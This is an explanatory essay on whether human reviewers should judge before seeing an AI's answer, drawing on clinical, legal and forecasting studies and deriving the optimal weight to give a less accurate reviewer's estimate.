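# Independent-first review when the AI is more accurate than its human reviewer

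## What independent-first review is, and the argument that it can backfire

In independent-first review, a person and an AI system judge the same case. The person, or reviewer, records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer and may revise it afterwards. In AI-first review, the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming or recording a judgment. Some people judge first by habit. General practice trainees in Germany interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) typically described working out their own diagnosis and then using a language model to check it. An employer can also require this order by using software that hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has committed to one.

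In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written patient cases and a customised version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. One group of 27 read the AI's analysis of each case before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then entered the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis, and kept or changed their answers.

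The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after revising. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but the trial had the power to detect only a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps.

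The 75% is a measure of the physicians' solo judgment: what a reviewer concludes without having seen the AI's answer. The accuracy gap is the AI's accuracy alone minus the reviewer's accuracy alone on the same cases, here 12 points. It can be far wider. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, unaided clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases and GPT-5 had it in 77.1%, a gap of about 40 points. (Clinicians with the AI's help reached 57.5%.)

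Blinding means withholding the AI's answer from the reviewer. Everett and colleagues blinded one group until its members had recorded a judgment; a stricter design never shows them the answer. Error correlation is the degree to which the human and the AI err on the same cases and in the same direction. It rises when both mistake the same patient's lymphoma for tuberculosis, and falls when they make mistakes on different patients. It can't be calculated from average scores alone, such as 85% and 82%.

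### Why have the reviewer judge first

People who have seen an answer tend to drift towards it, which is usually called automation bias when the answer comes from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, a wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so drops in a clinic may not be the same size. Training does not seem to eliminate the effect. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, in which those who received ChatGPT suggestions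 with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower.

The order in which people read AI output and other information can change how much the AI output influences them. In the *First Impressions* (2026) experiment, an AI summary moved people's ratings more when they read it before user reviews than after. The user reviews had the same influence in either position.

Once reviewers drift toward the AI's answers, their agreement with it stops being evidence that those answers are right. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, a reviewer gets 75 right, and their errors are unrelated. On average, both will be right on 67.5 cases and both wrong on 2.5. They are therefore right about 96% of the time when they agree, so a hospital can be more confident in an answer they share than in the AI's answer alone. Now suppose the reviewer reads the AI's answer first and always goes along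 with it. The two agree on all 100 cases and are right on 90, the same number the AI gets right without a reviewer.

### The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed a remedy for this from clinical medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick first reaction. Such devices are called cognitive forcing functions. In the experiment, 199 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They had help from a simulated AI, which the researchers had set to recognise the right ingredient 75% of the time.

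Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Three others were meant to make people think. One asked people to decide first and then let them update their decision, one made them wait 30 seconds, and one showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Only the first of these three is independent-first review. The main results pool all three, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is weaker evidence for judging first in particular than its reputation might suggest.

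When the AI was wrong, people shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time when choosing which ingredient to remove. Forcing lowered this over-reliance to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, the advantage nearly disappeared. People were correct 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with the AI but no forcing, compared with 42% for people with no AI and 75% for the AI alone. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored questions, so a 19-point gain on those questions should have raised the average by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. By subtraction, forcing must have lowered accuracy by around five points on the questions where the AI was right. People had become more willing to reject the AI's answer, even when they should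 have accepted it. They also tended to do best on the questions the AI got wrong when using the designs they trusted and liked least.

### The argument against judging first

An AI that is right 75% of the time is a modest adviser. If a stronger one took its place, the cases where people gain by resisting it would shrink and the cases where they lose would grow. Stated in full, the argument runs:

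1. Seeing the AI's answer ties the reviewer's errors to the AI's.
2. Judging first keeps the two sets of errors apart.
3. Separate errors help only as far as the solo judgment adds information, meaning that it reveals something about the right answer once the AI's answer is already known.
4. A reviewer who is much weaker than the AI adds little, yet gives a view too much weight after stating it.
5. So beyond some accuracy gap, judging first lowers the accuracy of the final decision.

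Fairly direct evidence supports the claim that order changes how closely people's errors follow the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. They saw the AI's verdicts either alongside the image (AI-first) or only after making a provisional diagnosis (independent-first). On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, AI-first readers were more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The study was small, and overall accuracy barely differed between AI-first (91%) and independent-first (90%). The AI alone was 94% accurate.

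Having the reviewer judge first keeps the reviewer's errors separate from the AI's only if the AI doesn't see the reviewer's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers in along with the case. Although the design called for an independent analysis, the AI's output contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of such cases, compared with 3% when the AI had only the case. Part of the second opinion those physicians received was therefore their own answer repeated back to them, which makes the trial a poor test of independence.

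Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the same effect in 21 configurations of eight models, on 61 published case records. When given a clinician's reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning settings turned up. Newer models may be less affected, but it is simpler to withhold the reviewer's answer from the AI until both have finished.

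The crux is what happens when the two disagree. Go back to the AI that gets 90% right and the reviewer who gets 75% right. With unrelated errors they disagree on 30 cases in 100, and the AI is right on 22.5 of those. A reviewer who gave way every time would finish at 90%. One who held on to the solo judgment in two-thirds of the disagreements, no matter who was right, would finish at 80%. In general, if *h* is the share of disagreements in which the reviewer holds on, and holding on has nothing to do with being right, then

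final accuracy = AI accuracy − *h* × accuracy gap.

Error correlation does not appear in this formula. Keeping the reviewer's errors independent of the AI's improves the final decision only if the reviewer can tell in which disagreements their solo judgment is right.

People have some of that ability, but not much. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten data sets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people's judgment clashed with the AI's, they kept their own in 80% of the cases where they were right and 66% of the cases where the AI was right. At those rates, the reviewer in the example finishes at 81%, nine points below the AI. If the AI were right 78% of the time instead of 90%, a reviewer with the same habits would match it. That is the sense of "some accuracy gap" in the argument, though the calculation assumes that errors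 are unrelated and that people stay just as stubborn as the AI improves.

Reviewers' stubbornness also varies a lot between settings. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, readers who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, moved about halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's. Halfway may be too much or too little, because the weight a solo judgment deserves depends on how accurate it is and how far its errors overlap with the AI's.

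The argument also has a gap. Its conclusion compares two orders of review, but the sums above compare a reviewer with the AI working alone. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first also overrule it, sometimes wrongly. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, described a study of 227 radiologists. The AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet giving them its help produced no average improvement, because they gave its output too little weight. If people neglect a better adviser whether they hear from it first or second, the order is not the cause. The argument holds only if stating a view first makes reviewers resist a correct AI *more* than they otherwise would, by enough to outweigh the AI errors they catch. Average accuracy is also only one aim, and a clinic might accept a slightly lower average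 in exchange for catching the rare mistake that kills a patient.

### Three arrangements that often get confused

"Independent review" can refer to at least three different set-ups, and the argument does not bear on them equally.

In the most familiar arrangement, the reviewer judges first and then combines that judgment with the AI's. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes its stages: an initial human prediction, the AI's advice, and the human's final decision. This is independent-first review in the strict sense. The whole argument applies to it because the same person states a view and then determines the self-weight, the share of the final answer that comes from that view.

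The reviewer can also judge first and leave the combining to a fixed rule. The rule that Berger and colleagues tested accepts the answer whenever a person and an AI, judging separately, agree. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The combiner (the person or procedure that turns the two judgments into one decision) is now a procedure, so nobody can cling to an opinion after seeing the AI's. A weak reviewer can still do damage as the tiebreaker, by often voting for the wrong side. The rule was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten data sets, but it did about 12 points worse on the cases where the AI was wrong. Its overall success is not evidence for letting reviewers judge first and then revise, because no one revises under the rule.

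Finally, the reviewer may never see the AI's answer, with no rule to merge the two judgments, so the reviewer's solo judgment is the decision. Rajpurkar's proposal includes a version of this. The AI reads the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians take the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. A clinician who feels sure of a case therefore decides it without the AI's output. Drifting and clinging cannot occur, and accuracy on those cases is the clinician's own. If the AI would have been more accurate even on those cases, giving them to the clinician lowers accuracy on them, on average, by the full gap between the two.

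## How much weight a less accurate forecaster deserves

A reviewer who moves halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, as the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* roughly did, gives the two estimates equal weight. When the judgments are numbers, such as the length of a hospital stay in days, there is an exact formula for the weight that the reviewer's estimate deserves. (Yes-or-no verdicts need a different one.)

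Let *k* be the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors divided by that of the AI's. Standard deviation measures the typical size of an error, so at *k* = 2 the reviewer's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. Assume also that both judges are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. If past records show that a reviewer guesses two days too high on average, the combiner can subtract two days before combining the estimates.

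### Deriving the best weight

Call the self-weight *w*. The final estimate is *w* times the reviewer's estimate plus (1 − *w*) times the AI's, and the errors mix in the same proportions. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. In units that make the AI's error variance equal to 1, the error variance of the final estimate is

*w*²*k*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rk*

The first term comes from the reviewer's errors, the second from the AI's, and the third from their tendency to err together. Collecting the powers of *w* gives

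1 − 2*w*(1 − *rk*) + *w*²(1 + *k*² − 2*rk*)

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve that passes through 1 at *w* = 0, where the AI decides alone. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

best weight on the reviewer = (1 − *rk*) / (1 + *k*² − 2*rk*)

Putting that weight back into the curve gives the share of the AI's error variance that remains:

remaining share = *k*²(1 − *r*²) / (1 + *k*² − 2*rk*)

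The formula for the weight comes from *The Combination of Forecasts* by Bates and Granger (1969), who tried out their methods on forecasts of airline passenger traffic.

Suppose the AI's predictions of hospital stays are typically off by two days and a doctor's by four, and their errors are unrelated. The AI predicts 10 days for a patient and the doctor predicts 15. Here *k* is 2, so the doctor's estimate should get a weight of 0.2, and the best combined prediction is 11 days. Over many patients, weighting the predictions this way cuts the AI's error variance by a fifth, and the typical error falls from 2 days to about 1.8.

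The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* show how to estimate the same weight from past records with a regression. For each past case, the regression uses two differences, the reviewer's estimate minus the AI's and the true value minus the AI's. It fits a line through the origin that predicts the second difference from the first. If the truth tends to lie a fifth of the way from the AI's estimate to the reviewer's, the slope is 0.2, which is also the best weight to give the reviewer. For numerical estimates, the slope directly tests whether the reviewer adds information. A slope of zero means that, on average, the size of the reviewer's disagreement doesn't help correct the AI's estimate.

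| *k* | Best weight, *r* = 0 | Remaining share, *r* = 0 | Best weight, *r* = 0.3 | Remaining share, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.99 |

### What unrelated errors are worth

When two forecasters are equally accurate, the share of error variance that remains after averaging their forecasts simplifies to (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Each 0.1 drop in *r* removes another five percentage points, and if their errors are uncorrelated, the average has half the error variance of either forecast alone.

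In Bates and Granger's airline example, which is close to this case, two statistical methods forecast the passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces the table, which lists mean squared errors of 196 and 188 for the two methods and 150 for their plain average. If both sets of errors averaged zero, their correlation was about 0.56. Even with this fairly high correlation, averaging gave a mean squared error a fifth lower than the better method's. If the correlation had been the same but one method's errors had been twice as large as the other's, the best weight on the less accurate method would have been slightly below zero.

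If the reviewer's error variance is *k*² times the AI's and their errors are unrelated, combining their estimates can remove at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of the AI's error variance. This is 50% at *k* = 1, 20% at *k* = 2, 10% at *k* = 3 and 4% at *k* = 5. Combining could remove more only if their errors tended to go in opposite directions. The limit falls quickly because giving weight to the reviewer's estimate also adds the reviewer's own errors. As *k* grows, the combiner has to give that estimate less weight, so it cancels less of the AI's error.

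The benefit of decorrelation does not decline immediately as *k* rises, though. Lowering the error correlation from 0.3 to 0 removes 15 points of error variance when the judges are equal, 16 points when *k* is 2, 10 points when *k* is 3, and no more than four when *k* is 5. Decorrelation is therefore still useful when the AI's errors are half the size of the reviewer's, but it helps little when they are a fifth of the size, even if the combiner applies exactly the right weight.

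A hospital can narrow the gap by averaging several reviewers' answers, but this helps less if the reviewers tend to err together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. For equally accurate reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5, that number never exceeds two, however many people the hospital asks. If each reviewer's errors are three times the size of the AI's, even an unlimited panel has a *k* of about 2.1. Combining the panel's average with the AI's answer could then remove about 18% of the AI's error variance, compared with 10% for a single reviewer, provided that the human errors are unrelated to the AI's.

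### Zero and negative weights

The best weight on the reviewer reaches zero when *r* = 1/*k*. That happens at an error correlation of 0.5 for a reviewer whose errors are twice as large as the AI's, 0.33 at three times and 0.2 at five times. This is why the third row of the table changes so much between its two halves. At an error correlation of 0.3, combining two equally accurate judgments still reduces error variance by 35%, but adding a reviewer at *k* = 3 gives almost no benefit.

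*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) gives a simple case exactly on the threshold, in which one forecast equals the other plus unrelated noise. A reviewer who starts from the AI's estimate and moves it up or down at random produces such a forecast. The reviewer's error is the AI's error plus that noise, so the reviewer's number adds no information about where the AI went wrong, and the best final estimate is the AI's own.

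Above the threshold, the reviewer's best weight is negative, so the best estimate lies on the opposite side of the AI's estimate from the reviewer's. For example, *k* = 3 and *r* = 0.5 give a weight of −0.07. If the AI predicts a stay of 10 days and the doctor predicts 17, the best combined prediction is 9.5. This can make sense when the same misleading feature affects both. Suppose a scan finding looks alarming but usually clears up by itself, and it leads the AI to overestimate the stay a little and the doctor to overestimate it a lot. When the doctor's number is much higher than the AI's, the patient probably has that finding, so the AI's number is probably too high as well. The doctor's estimate is useful here because it indicates which way the AI has erred. This explains the last row of the table, where the remaining share at *r* = 0.3 falls back from 0.999 to 0.99. A person revising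 their own answer is unlikely to move past the AI's estimate, so in practice a reviewer at or above the threshold should give their own view no weight.

A computer can apply a negative weight, but only if someone can estimate it reliably, and small errors in *r* can make the combined forecast much worse when two forecasts are similar. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, combined predictions of US gross national product from four leading econometric models. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. In one quarter, the four growth forecasts ranged from 3.3% to 8.5%, and actual growth was 6.8%. The "optimal" weights, estimated from the previous five quarters, ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a combined forecast of −9.0%.

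Forecasters usually respond by setting negative weights to zero. *Too similar to combine?* finds that this improves the combined forecast when the forecasts are highly correlated and similarly accurate, because it makes the estimated weights more stable. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that forbidding negative weights has the same effect as shrinking the estimated variances and covariances of the forecasts that would otherwise have received them. But zero is not always the best cut-off. Radchenko and colleagues found that allowing slightly negative weights could sometimes improve accuracy by more than 10% in data from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

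### Splitting the difference

A plain average sets *w* to one half, which makes the error variance (1 + *k*² + 2*rk*)/4. It beats the AI alone when that is less than 1, or

*k* < √(3 + *r*²) − *r*

With unrelated errors, the limit on *k* is about 1.73. It drops to 1.46 at *r* = 0.3 and 1.30 at *r* = 0.5. If a reviewer's typical error is twice the AI's, a simple average of their forecasts is therefore less accurate than the AI's forecast alone, even if their errors are unrelated. At *k* = 3 with unrelated errors, the average has 2.5 times the AI's error variance, so its typical error is 58% larger than the AI's.

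The curve is symmetrical about its lowest point, so the final estimate beats the AI alone exactly when the self-weight is between zero and twice the best weight. At *r* = 0, the reviewer's view can count for up to 40% before it does net harm if *k* = 2, up to 20% if *k* = 3, and under 8% if *k* = 5.

Reducing the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the AI's doesn't make up for a reviewer who puts too much weight on their own estimate. At *k* = 3 and *r* = 0.3, a reviewer who always averages their estimate with the AI's has 2.95 times the AI's error variance. Making the errors uncorrelated lowers that to 2.5 times. This improvement is larger than any a perfect combiner could get at the same accuracy gap, but the result is still far worse than using the AI's estimate alone.

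### Why simple averages do so well in forecasting

Research on forecasting seems to point the other way. In many studies, a plain average of forecasts has matched or beaten weights calculated to be optimal. The economist Graham Elliott points out that Bates and Granger noticed how well averaging did in their original paper. The result has held up well enough since then that economists call it the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Stock and Watson with coining the name in 2004.

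In the GNP study, Clemen and Winkler compared methods on nominal and real GNP at four forecast horizons each, testing them only on quarters not used to fit the weights. The plain average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower, on average, than weights estimated from the previous 20 quarters. Weighting each model only by its own accuracy, and ignoring the correlations, reduced the error by 17.4%. Even picking whichever model had been *worst* in the previous quarter beat the estimated weights by 10.6%.

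The usual explanation is that weights estimated from few cases are noisy. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, notes that Laplace had met a version of the problem by 1818. He derived a formula for combining two estimates, then concluded that it was unusable because he didn't know how the errors were distributed. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out what the noise costs. If an estimated weight is slightly off, the combined forecast shifts by the size of that mistake times the disagreement between the two forecasts. When the weight's noise is unrelated to the forecasts being combined, this adds

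variance of the estimated weight × variance of the disagreement

to the error variance. A fixed weight of one half has no such noise. If the best weight is close to one half anyway, estimating it brings the penalty and almost no gain.

Some economists dispute that account. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that noise in the underlying forecasting models can easily hide even large differences between sets of weights, so it is hard for standard tests to show that one set is better than another. Others blame changes in the economy, which make last year's best weights wrong this year. These explanations concern how well past data can identify or confirm the best weights, so none of them justifies a weight of one half when the best weight is known to be near zero.

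The forecasters in the GNP study were near equals. Judged by mean squared error, the worst of the four models never had a typical error more than about 21% larger than the best one's, so *k* was at most 1.21. Clemen and Winkler recommended treating forecasters as interchangeable only if they are "all in the same 'league'", and suggested that averaging would be less attractive when their performance differed more. Even among these near equals, averaging had a lower mean squared error than the best single model in only two of the eight comparisons. There is still a good reason to average economic forecasts, because nobody could have been sure in advance which model would be best. That reason is weaker for a clinic that has tested its AI and its doctors on the same cases, because it has evidence of which is more accurate.

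Advice about combining human judgments often has the same limit. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, recommend equal weights unless there are "very strong reasons" to favour one estimate. Much of their evidence comes from people averaging two of their own guesses, which tend to be about equally accurate. Their exception covers reasons such as a large, measured accuracy gap.

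Suppose there are two judges, someone estimates the reviewer's weight from *n* past cases with the regression described earlier, and the errors follow a normal distribution. Noise in that estimate raises the error variance above its lowest possible value by a fraction 1/(*n* − 2), or about 6% for 20 cases. The table gives the resulting error variance as a multiple of the AI's own.

| Reviewer | Plain average | Weight estimated from 20 cases | AI alone |
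|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1.1, *r* = 0 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1 |
| *k* = 3, *r* = 0 | 2.50 | 0.95 | 1 |
| *k* = 3, *r* = 0.3 | 2.95 | 1.05 | 1 |

The first row reproduces the puzzle, since the average beats the estimated weight. In the other two rows the average is by far the worst choice. Weighting each judge only by accuracy, the other simple method that did well on GNP, does better than the average but can also do worse than the AI alone. At *k* = 3 it gives the reviewer a weight of 0.1 whatever the error correlation. If *r* is really 0.5, the combined estimate has 17% more error variance than the AI alone.

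A recent test on electricity demand shows that a weaker source can damage a strong forecast. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the official day-ahead forecasts for seven European zones with software that predicts and corrects a forecast's errors, as reported in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*. Where the official forecast was already most accurate, applying a single correction method in full raised the mean squared error by as much as 102%. The researchers also combined the original forecast with two corrected versions, using nonnegative weights that shifted according to each one's past errors. This combination lowered the average error in all seven zones. The test involved no human judges, but the weights moved with measured performance, as they should under the formula.

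The lesson of the puzzle is to prefer a simple fixed weight when data are scarce, and for a reviewer much less accurate than the AI, that weight is zero. At *k* = 3 with unrelated errors, it takes at least a dozen past cases to estimate a weight that can be expected to produce better forecasts than the AI alone. If the error correlation is 0.3, it takes more than 800.

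## What a reviewer can add to a more accurate AI

The weights in the last section are averages over all cases. A reviewer who deserves almost no weight on average may still know something decisive about a few cases, and her accuracy when she works alone doesn't reliably predict whether she does.

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. Reviewer A gets 85 right, but her 15 errors include all ten of the AI's. The two disagree on only five cases, and the AI is right on all of them, so A can never correct it. Reviewer B gets only 60 right, but in five cases she knows something the AI doesn't. For example, a patient's daughter may have told her that he stopped taking his pills a month ago. B recognises these five cases and gets them right, while the AI gets half of them wrong on average. If a clinic follows B on those five and the AI on the other 95, it will be right 92.5% of the time.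 If it chose its reviewer by solo accuracy, it would pick A and stay at 90%.

In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who kept her own view in disagreements lowered accuracy in proportion to the accuracy gap. That calculation assumed that keeping her view had nothing to do with being right. The assumption doesn't hold for B, who knows when to keep hers, but she has little room for error. On the other 95 cases, she is right about 58% of the time and the AI about 92%. If their errors on those cases are unrelated, each time she overrules the AI on one of them loses about 0.8 of a correct answer on average. About three such overrulings per 100 cases would cancel the gain from her private facts.

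Someone who used all evidence perfectly would lose nothing by also receiving a judgment that the reviewer made before seeing the AI's answer, because they could ignore the judgment if it was worthless. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as how much it lowers expected error when used optimally, which can't be negative. The paper proves that, for squared error and some other common measures, a person's actual gain from a second source is the value the source adds to what the person already has, minus a penalty for misusing it.

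Their theorem is about a person who receives an AI's advice, but the same algebra applies when a reviewer's view is added to the AI's answer. The reviewer in the last section made errors three times as large as the AI's and unrelated to them. With the best weighting, her estimates would reduce the AI's error variance by 10%. Splitting the difference instead adds a misuse penalty of 160% of the AI's error variance, which brings the final error variance to 2.5 times the AI's.

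### How blinding can still cost accuracy

Real combiners are imperfect and seldom receive everything the reviewer knows, so blinding can lower accuracy if the combiner misuses her first judgment or her recorded verdict leaves out too much. Blinding can also stop her from learning something from the AI's answer that she could not have found alone.

One common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both mean an 83% chance, provided they rely on separate evidence. Suppose instead that both react to the same shadow on the same X-ray and always flag the same patients. Two flags then still mean only a 6.5% chance. A doctor who records a diagnosis and then takes the AI's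 matching answer as confirmation might start a risky treatment for a patient who is probably healthy. Judging first doesn't prevent this mistake, because it keeps the AI's answer from influencing the doctor but both still rely on the same evidence. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, reports that Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his collaborators found this double-counting among radiologists, who also gave the AI too little weight.

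Clinicians also seem to err mainly by giving the AI's answer too little weight in the data that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) collected for *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* In seven clinical data sets, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The paper's central theorem is little more than arithmetic. If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, and they never change an answer that the AI shares, the final decisions beat the AI only if the clinicians' overrides are right more often than wrong. The table gives the counts, which are more informative than the theorem. It treats a case as an override if the clinician kept an answer that differed from the AI's.

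| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
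| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The final decisions beat the AI only where the clinicians were already slightly better than it. In the four data sets where the final decisions failed to beat the AI, Campagner and colleagues' counts show that clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 86% of the time. Those who were wrong when the AI was right kept theirs 66% of the time, much like the people in the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed. These counts suggest that the clinicians were quite willing to resist the AI and did so too often, whereas Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But all four data sets used a simulated AI, and the counts cover only clinicians who judged first, so they can't show whether judging first made the clinicians stubborn.

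A recorded verdict can also leave out much of what the reviewer knows. If Reviewer B writes down only "yes" or "no", nobody else can tell which five verdicts rest on a private fact. If we assume again that her errors on the other 95 cases are unrelated to the AI's, she disagrees with the AI on about 44 cases and is right on about seven of them. Anyone who saw only the two verdicts should therefore side with the AI every time, and accuracy would stay at 90%. A one-line note about the daughter's phone call would recover the missing 2.5 points. In independent-first review, B combines the judgments herself and still remembers the call, so this loss mainly affects designs in which a colleague or a fixed rule combines them.

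### Solving and checking

Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone can check that it equals 83 × 97 by subtracting 249 (83 × 3) from 8,300. Someone who tries to factor it unaided will usually give up or guess, so their solo judgment adds nothing to an AI that finds the right factors 90% of the time. If the same person sees the AI's factors, they can tell almost with certainty whether the AI is wrong.

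A reviewer like this contributes only after seeing the AI's answer. If a clinic never shows her the answer, it loses her whole contribution. Independent-first review keeps some of it, because she eventually sees the answer, but by then she has spent time on a problem she couldn't solve and may feel obliged to defend what she wrote down.

Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it. If the AI's answer is that 8,053 is prime, no single multiplication can confirm it. The reviewer would have to try dividing by every prime up to 89, which is how she would solve the problem herself. Many real reviews are like this, especially when the AI's answer is that something is absent. A reviewer can confirm a quotation from page 12 of a file in seconds, but to confirm that the file contains no proof of payment, she has to read all of it. In such cases, seeing the answer first helps the reviewer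 little, and she might as well judge the case herself.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, published in July 2026, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested people on a task that involved a lot of checking. When someone who has been sued doesn't respond, a court can rule for the other side by default. In California, a company that buys old debts and sues to collect them must first meet certain legal requirements, such as documenting the date of the last payment. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's review is often the only safeguard. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

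The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that looks for relevant passages in a case file and discards any quotation it can't find in the original. It then marks each requirement as satisfied or not, with links to the evidence. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group, scored against the majority verdict of three trained annotators.

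Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students using the assistant 94%. The aided students' lead over the unaided students was statistically significant, but their one-point lead over the assistant alone was not. They also spent 26% less time on each requirement than the unaided students.

Unaided students were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement, but students who used it finished a point ahead of it. Since they caught most of its mistakes yet gained only a point, they must also have changed two or three of its correct answers in every hundred to wrong ones. The study is therefore good evidence that the assistant makes people more accurate, but weak evidence that people improve on the assistant's answers.

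The assistant reduced errors most on requirements that involve searching many pages for one fact. Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and about half as many errors about the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. They also confirmed these facts around 30% faster. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the reduction in time was smaller and not statistically significant. On whether the company had asked for more money than its original complaint allowed, students with the assistant were right 91% of the time, only one percentage point more often than unaided students and two points less often than the assistant alone. Worledge and colleagues suggest that future work look for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one.

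No group in the study judged first and then saw the assistant's answers, so the study doesn't show how that order would have affected accuracy. It does show how much time judging first would add, since unaided students spent about 49 seconds on each requirement, or nearly six minutes per case. Experienced court staff are presumably quicker, but a reviewer with four minutes who first searched the file alone might have no time left to check the assistant's citations.

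### Testing for added information

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers add information by checking whether their judgments still predict the truth among past cases to which the AI gave the same answer. Suppose the AI estimated a 30% risk of a complication for each of 200 patients. If the complication was more common among the patients their doctors worried about, the doctors knew something that the AI's estimate didn't reflect.

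*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) reports a stricter version of this test, on 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors have to decide whether to admit these patients or send them home. Guidelines recommend using the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a risk score based on nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine facts and then, on paper, swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors had no useful information beyond those facts, a swap should improve their record as often as it worsens it. Out of 1,000 pairs, a swap would have made the record worse in 42 and better in two. In the rest it made no difference, because the two patients had the same outcome or received the same decision. The doctors could evidently tell apart some patients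 who matched on all nine facts.

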